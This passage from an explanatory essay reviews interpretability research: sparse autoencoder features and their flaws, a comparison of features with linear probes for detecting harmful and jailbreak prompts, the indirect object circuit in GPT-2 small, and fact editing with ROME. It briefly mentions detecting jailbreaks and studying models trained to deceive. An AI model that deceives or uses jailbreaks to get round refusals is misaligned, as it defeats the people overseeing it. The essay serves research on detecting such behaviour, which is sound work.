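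Features may also have parts. Paulo and Belrose cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025), which showed that another autoencoder can break features down into more specific ones. As a hypothetical example, it might rebuild a "French wine" feature from "France" and "wine".

In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a defect called feature absorption. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", but the first does not activate on "lion". The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total activation, causes this. If the network represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), the word "lion" produces (1, 1). Two separate units would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single unit with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ.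 Training therefore favours a "lion" unit that includes the letter L, and anyone who uses the L feature to find words that start with L will miss "lion".

The same calculation gave contracts their own unit, but there the merged direction was a real third feature, while here it is two features that occur together. The penalty is lower for the merged unit in both cases, so the objective does not distinguish the two cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. How much absorption matters in practice varies. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their own autoencoders, although the existing measure may not suit the type of layer they studied.

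### Comparison with simple probes

An imperfect list of features could still be useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether features help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a few well-chosen features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe that uses every activation is more likely to pick up accidental patterns.

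A linear probe and detectors built from sparse autoencoder features were trained on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature fit even the training prompts well. About 20 features together did, but they scored distinctly lower than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

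Linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations scored up to 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoders had lost some relevant information, which explains part of the gap. The rest is harder to interpret, as Smith and colleagues admit. Even a perfect autoencoder would do badly here if the model has no simple concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many weak clues. The experiment is therefore evidence against using features as detectors, but it is only weak evidence about whether the features are real.

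*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods on many datasets. It lists earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each involved a single example and that the alternatives were not always strong. Features sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once it tried harder to find a good alternative.

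In 2024 the Google DeepMind team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic properties as its two main goals. After its own experiment and similar results elsewhere, it gave fundamental research on them lower priority. It planned to continue other interpretability work, including studying how models differ from one another and examining models trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider sparse autoencoders useless, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

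### Finding concepts that nobody had looked for

Defenders reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, while an autoencoder can find something unexpected because it needs no labels. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

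Sparse autoencoder features have helped researchers notice things they had missed. One of the three base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' model puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They had not known that such a small model distinguished these strings from other base64. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data before the main comparison, so the features had helped the linear probe that later outperformed them.

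Simpler methods can sometimes uncover similar flaws, as Kantamneni and colleagues did by reading the texts that scored highest on a linear probe. But a probe requires a labelled dataset and gives the researcher one direction to inspect instead of thousands. A more serious objection, from Smith and colleagues, is that the features had mainly taught them about their data, not the model.

The lack of a unique list of features matters much less when researchers use autoencoders to suggest hypotheses. Two autoencoders that share only 30 per cent of their features provide more ideas than one, and a researcher can test each idea by other means. But a list that may be incomplete is far less useful for confirming that a model has no feature for deception, because the feature may be missing from that run.

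### Newer designs

Researchers have also tried to fix the method with Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller lists of features inside larger ones and require each smaller list to rebuild the activations by itself. This protects general features, because a short list has too few units to give every word with L its own. Smith and colleagues considered the design promising and credited it with substantial progress against absorption. But it was one of the three designs that found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic artificial test.

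Transcoders are trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so they describe a step of the computation instead of a single set of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for switching to them, and Anthropic used a version of them to study how a model plans rhymes. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and explicitly do not claim that their results apply to them.

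### A past failure or a current claim

The pessimistic argument applies the failure rate of past claims to current ones. Critics who count sparse autoencoders among the past failures, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, therefore cannot also present them as a current method that those failures give reason to doubt. Yet research on the basic questions continues, judging by the titles of two papers from October 2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. According to the second paper's subtitle, similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

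Some claims about sparse autoencoders belong in the record of past failures, while others still stand. Later work has refuted the assumption that good reconstruction and readable labels are enough to show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned. The lists of features that current autoencoders produce are not unique, so there is no good reason to treat any one of them as the network's own. Features make better detectors only on occasional datasets, such as some with many wrong labels. Bricken and colleagues' claim that features are easier to read than neurons still stands for the small model they studied, as does their evidence that particular features affect its output. Researchers can also use features to generate hypotheses, though it is still unclear how often this works better than simpler methods.

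We don't yet know whether newer designs can recover a network's own features, so the claim that they can is among those whose outcome the argument is meant to predict. Researchers still often judge these designs by reconstruction and readability. Claims that also rest on changing a feature and observing the output have better support. But Korznikov and colleagues' frozen autoencoders did well enough on this kind of test that a good editing score is little evidence unless it is compared with a random autoencoder's score.

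## Circuits found by switching components off or swapping their activity

Steering one feature, or setting it to zero, tests only that feature. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers use similar experiments to look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. One much-studied circuit supplies the missing last word of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

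### Activation patching on one sentence

The sentence should end with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token at the final "to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the model's performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

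Activation patching traces this difference to particular components. The logit differences below are invented:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and save every activation. No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.
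3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved output from the second sentence.
4. Compare the results. If the difference falls to 1.5, the head's normal output helps the model choose Mary. If it stays at 3.5, either the head is irrelevant or other components make up for its loss.

The choice of second sentence limits what the experiment can detect. If a head encodes only that a name should come next, its output will be nearly the same for both sentences, so swapping that output will change little.

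Wang and colleagues refined the method into path patching, in which the swapped output reaches only a chosen destination, without passing through other attention heads. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

To test whether the heads they had found were enough, they switched off all the others. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average value. So they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, including that a name comes next.

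### The indirect object circuit

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. (A conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.) The "S" in the table stands for the subject, John.

| Class of heads | Claimed role in the example |
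|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
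| Name mover heads | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are switched off |

Evidence beyond attention patterns also supports these roles. To check that the three name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed from the weights what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred. Altering that position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while using different names in the same positions had less than 8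 per cent.

They set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit performs about as well as the full model when everything else is off. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. Another is minimality, which means that every head in the circuit matters. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in some test.

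The third criterion, completeness, is needed because a model may have two separate mechanisms for the same task, and a circuit that contains only one of them can still be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap between them of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads was even more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

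Wang and colleagues reported the failed test themselves, along with other gaps. They had not studied the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. The model still worked with almost any one MLP removed, but not with all the MLPs after the first layer removed. They also could not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. When they took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the output attended to neither name.

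The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model chooses its answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while a third mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Even so, the claim faced harder tests than most early saliency maps or neuron labels, so its later revisions are a more relevant precedent for current claims.

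### A wider role for the negative heads

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of the two, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to where it appeared and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

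To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped the head of every function except copy suppression and compared two changes in the model's predictions:

effect explained = 1 − (change caused by stripping the head) / (change caused by replacing its output with an average)

The result, 76.9 per cent, covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence. McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. They also linked this suppression to the "anti-induction heads" that other researchers had found in a different narrow task. The original label was therefore correct for sentences about Mary and John but described one instance of a more general function.

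### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

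Researchers gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. The logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers lose their input too, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less.

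Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". When researchers remove it, a later layer adds 1.5 more than usual, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Someone who judges importance by that drop will conclude that the removed layer hardly matters, although it normally supplies most of the answer. In one of McGrath and colleagues' examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after they disabled layer 18, and some later MLPs lowered the answer's logit by less than usual.

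Copy suppression explains part of this. When the name movers are off, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads stop pushing that prediction down. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the compensation in the indirect object task to the two negative heads, and found that the backup heads work differently. Little harm from removing a component is therefore unreliable evidence that it is unimportant. Great harm is better evidence that the component matters, but does not by itself show what the component does.

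### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in how researchers switch off the rest of the network. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation method. In Wang and colleagues' test, the averaged outputs still carried the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only had to choose between names. If those outputs had been set to zero, the circuit would have had to supply that information as well. A score of 87 per cent therefore means little unless we know which of these tasks the circuit performed.

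Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Those that researchers had deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, which shows that the tests can detect a real circuit and makes the mixed results for the discovered ones more informative.

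*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the indirect object circuit on variants of the task, including sentences in which both names occur twice, and found a different kind of mismatch. The circuit did much better than the full model. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second mentions of the two names. In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to the second "John", because the heads that detect duplicates are active mainly there. The circuit therefore rejected John regardless of how often Mary's name occurred.

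An explanation of a model should also account for its mistakes, but this circuit avoids mistakes that the model makes. Most of the circuit's heads kept similar attention patterns on the new prompts, so the descriptions of individual heads may still be right even though the circuit as a whole does not reproduce the model's behaviour outside the original templates.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

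Researchers now usually find circuits with automated tools, which estimate the effect of each patch from gradients because patching every component separately is slow. The popular method EAP-IG multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by a gradient averaged along the line between the two inputs. It applies the idea behind integrated gradients, a technique for making saliency maps, to components instead of pixels. An alternative method, RelP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which is also used to make saliency maps.

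These tools require many choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, examined how much those choices matter for one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification. It varied seven settings, including the discovery method, the ablation method, the performance measure and the random sample of prompts, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

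Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how much of the network it depends on. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next, at 28.5 per cent, placed it mainly in late ones. Two circuits shared a median of 4 per cent of their combined connections.

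Differences in circuit size explain much of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and those two sizes were the most common. Even if a circuit of 10,000 connections contains all of a circuit of 10, their overlap is only 0.1 per cent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of conflicting statements fell to 27.5 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for random circuits, so discovered circuits are more stable than random ones. When the statements also left out size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most.

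Different circuits could still be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as another 2026 study had suggested. Mahale replies that the circuits gave correct answers on different sentences, and that their agreement was barely above chance. But at some sizes the circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time, which weakens this reply because they may not contain the mechanism at all. Mahale's study is better evidence that a published setting can produce a poor circuit than that GPT-2 has no stable mechanism for the task. It also did not retest the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to individual heads.

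### Shared parts, tied scores and movable roles

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits on five more recent models and six tasks, from addition to science questions. They first checked whether the same components recur across examples of a task. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the examples. Removing these components usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

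But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP the difference was 5.4 points. Both methods selected many of the same MLPs for every task, and removing those may lower accuracy on any task. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but only about 4 per cent of an example's neurons recurred in at least half of the examples.

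The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two studies may therefore find similar circuits because they used the same tool, rather than because the models share a mechanism.

Even the way a program breaks ties can make two models' circuits appear to agree. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model where three quarters of the weights were zero, and found an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by each head's number in the network, so it tended to pick the same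 heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Some of their other results were more robust. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on proofs using one rule stayed above 99 per cent. Circuits can therefore be specific to a task, at least in a model designed to have simple circuits.

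If a single head carries the instruction "add", moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, Qwen, a head seemed a good candidate in problems about clock times. Removing a set of five heads led by this one caused selective damage, and the type of operation could be read from the set's activations. Restoring the head's own activation within the same prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

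Quirke then copied the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the head was not carrying an instruction to add. None of the heads tested this way passed, although the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. The result counts against calling these particular heads "addition heads", but the models may still hold the instruction in other components or across many heads.

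### Induction heads

Claims about induction heads have held up better. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. In an early layer, a previous token head stores at the "Lovelace" position the information that the word before it was "Ada". When "Ada" recurs, the induction head uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and raises its logit as the next word. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in 2021 in small attention-only transformers.

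Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt, such as worked examples, to do better on later parts. Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse, they identified the heads by their copying behaviour, then tried to show that these heads do more than copy.

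The broader claim has needed revision. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads are a distinct mechanism from function vector heads, but correlated with them. A function vector head's output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Evidence connecting induction heads to in-context learning could therefore partly reflect the effects of function vector heads, unless an experiment separates the two.

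Studies keep confirming the narrower claim. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that continued repeated sequences of random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt studied induction heads in GPT-2 models and in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) starts from the same copying pattern in its study of InternLM2-1.8B, a model from a different developer.

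Random tokens are a good test because they have no subject matter. The label of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the collection of texts, but the label of a head that continues arbitrary sequences cannot depend on the topic of one collection. The claim is also modest because it covers only what the head does with a repeated sequence. In the indirect object circuit, induction heads seem to pass on the position of a repeated name instead of predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this.

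### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method meant to keep circuits from changing when someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an existing discovery tool on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the tool selects it consistently enough to show that its selection rate exceeds a threshold τ, and stays out if the tool rejects it as consistently. If the results are too inconsistent to decide either way, the method also leaves the component out.

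A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the decisions made would stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Deleting more examples strengthens the guarantee but leaves the tool fewer examples to use. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues reached guarantees for up to 59 changes.

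On the indirect object task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small used 12.9 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both circuits always gave the right answer. On a harder version with changed prompts, the certified circuit was right 91 per cent of the time, the ordinary circuit 85 per cent and the full model 79 per cent. Anani and colleagues count the higher accuracy as an advantage, but a circuit that outperforms its model may be solving the task in a way that the model does not, which is the fault that appeared when both names occurred twice.

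Their results for image classifiers have a related problem. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 7 per cent for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100 per cent on the crocodile photographs.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not to the discovery method, ablation or measure of performance. In Mahale's study, holding the random sample of prompts constant reduced the share of conflicting statements by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the measure of performance constant reduced it by 13.8 points. This suggests that certification does not address the larger sources of disagreement, although the comparison is rough because Mahale's statements were much coarser than a list of components.

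Later work has refuted the claims that the damage from removing a component measures its importance and that backup components exist only because of dropout. The indirect object circuit still holds as an incomplete account of how GPT-2 small handles the original kind of sentence. The role of its negative head was one instance of a wider function, and the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning needs to be qualified because other heads also contribute. Automated tools produce different circuits under different reasonable settings. The finding that name movers and induction heads copy tokens still stands, as does the prediction that repeating Mary's name makes the model less accurate.

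Current circuit claims still rest on patching and ablation, whose effects are often estimated from gradients. The better studies also use random controls, change the prompts or test whether the circuit transfers to a new context. This avoids some of the faults that later tests exposed in earlier claims.

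## Facts, variables and plans located by editing the model

In circuit studies, researchers disturb a model and see what breaks. Some researchers go further and change the model so that it gives a new answer they have chosen. They take success as evidence that they have found where the old answer was stored. This inference can fail, as can the realist's inference from a theory's success to its truth. An edit can change a model's answer without changing the place where the answer is stored, just as a shop assistant can change the price on a receipt by altering the till's software or the printer instead of the price list, where the price is stored.

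### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
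2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that activation.

Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and output them when the subject appears, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

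To test the hypothesis, they tried to overwrite single facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory in which a key k, the activations that represent the subject, retrieves a value Wk. The method first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", then changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)qᵀ

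where q is a list of numbers with q·k = 1. The new matrix therefore returns v for the Space Needle. A subject with key x has its output shifted by q·x times the same amount, so the method chooses q to overlap as little as possible with other keys.

In tests on 7,500 invented facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the edited model preferred the new answer almost every time, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. It still preferred the old answer for 75.4 per cent of similar subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

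But the formula works even if W never contained the old fact. It adds the difference between v and the layer's previous output, so it would produce the new value even in a layer that held nothing about the Space Needle. The agreement between tracing and editing was better evidence than the success of the edits, but that agreement was between averages over many facts.

### Edits that work where the fact is not

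In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing and editing agree on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalls correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet at every layer they tried except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

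The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures leave little for tracing to predict, since ROME nearly always succeeded outside the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and reinforcing one. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

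Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, not where an edit will work best. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. Meng and colleagues had conjectured much the same about the middle layers, so successful edits at many layers do not by themselves contradict them, but neither can a successful edit confirm that a particular layer stores a particular fact. Tracing is still useful, since it pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average.

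### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues had claimed, more specifically, that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact. They found these neurons with a version of integrated gradients and supported the claim by changing their activations. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. In BERT, it picked out the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another neuron for most pairings with "this" or "that".

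Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one, so the neuron seems to reflect word frequencies rather than a rule of grammar. The edits changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect word, such as "those" and "that" before "horses", in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which this kind of edit, applied to facts, produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

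ROME changes answers far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits carry over poorly to reversed or reworded prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

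This dispute is partly about the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction and that the reversed sentence needs a separate edit. A model can also store a pattern of word use in a specific place, so these failures are better evidence of how little an edit changes than of where the model stored the original fact.

### A patch through an unused pathway

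Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. They studied patches that change a component's activation h only along one direction v of length 1. If p is the size of h along v, and p′ is the size along v in a run on another input, the patched activation is

h + (p′ − p)v

A toy network of theirs shows the problem. It copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, a, b and c:

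a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = 0·a + 2·b + 1·c

Unit a varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit b could affect the output but is always zero. Unit c does all the work. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between a and b, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0):

1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Their sizes along v are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83.
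3. Adding 2.83 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The difference in a switches on b, a dormant pathway that no real input uses. The patch therefore gives exactly the output for the input 5, which makes v look like the place where the network represents its input, even though c, which normally carries the number, is still at 1.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLPs. The hidden layer of an MLP is usually about four times as wide as its output, which leaves many directions in it with no effect on anything later. An MLP that plays no part in a task can still receive information about the task and have a direction that would affect the answer, and a patch can combine the two.

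They tested this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. This method trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired outputs. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

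| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, as in the toy network, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Removing that part made little difference in the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so training a direction to produce the desired outputs can succeed in an MLP that has learned nothing.

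They repeated the experiment on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the Colosseum's city, but not after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also proved that for each such patch there is a rank-one edit of the weights with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. These edits changed the model's answers about as well as the patches did. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which may explain what Hase and colleagues saw. But ROME chooses its edits differently, so they may work in some other way.

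### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Several developers of distributed alignment search objected, including Atticus Geiger, who had also co-authored the Makelov paper. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion would also reject correct explanations. In the toy network, the correct direction is unit c, or (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the correct direction appears to depend on the part that does not affect the output.

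This calculation leaves the first part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and say that this would make the problem worse. But the patching formula gives exactly 5 for the rescaled direction, so unit c passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this toy network affects the output. We therefore cannot use this network to determine whether the test is sound in larger ones.

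Their general argument is more persuasive. Activations vary across inputs in many ways, some of which have no effect later in the model. A direction that tracks a real variable will usually include some of this inactive variation, so a patch that loses part of its effect when the variation is removed is not necessarily spurious.

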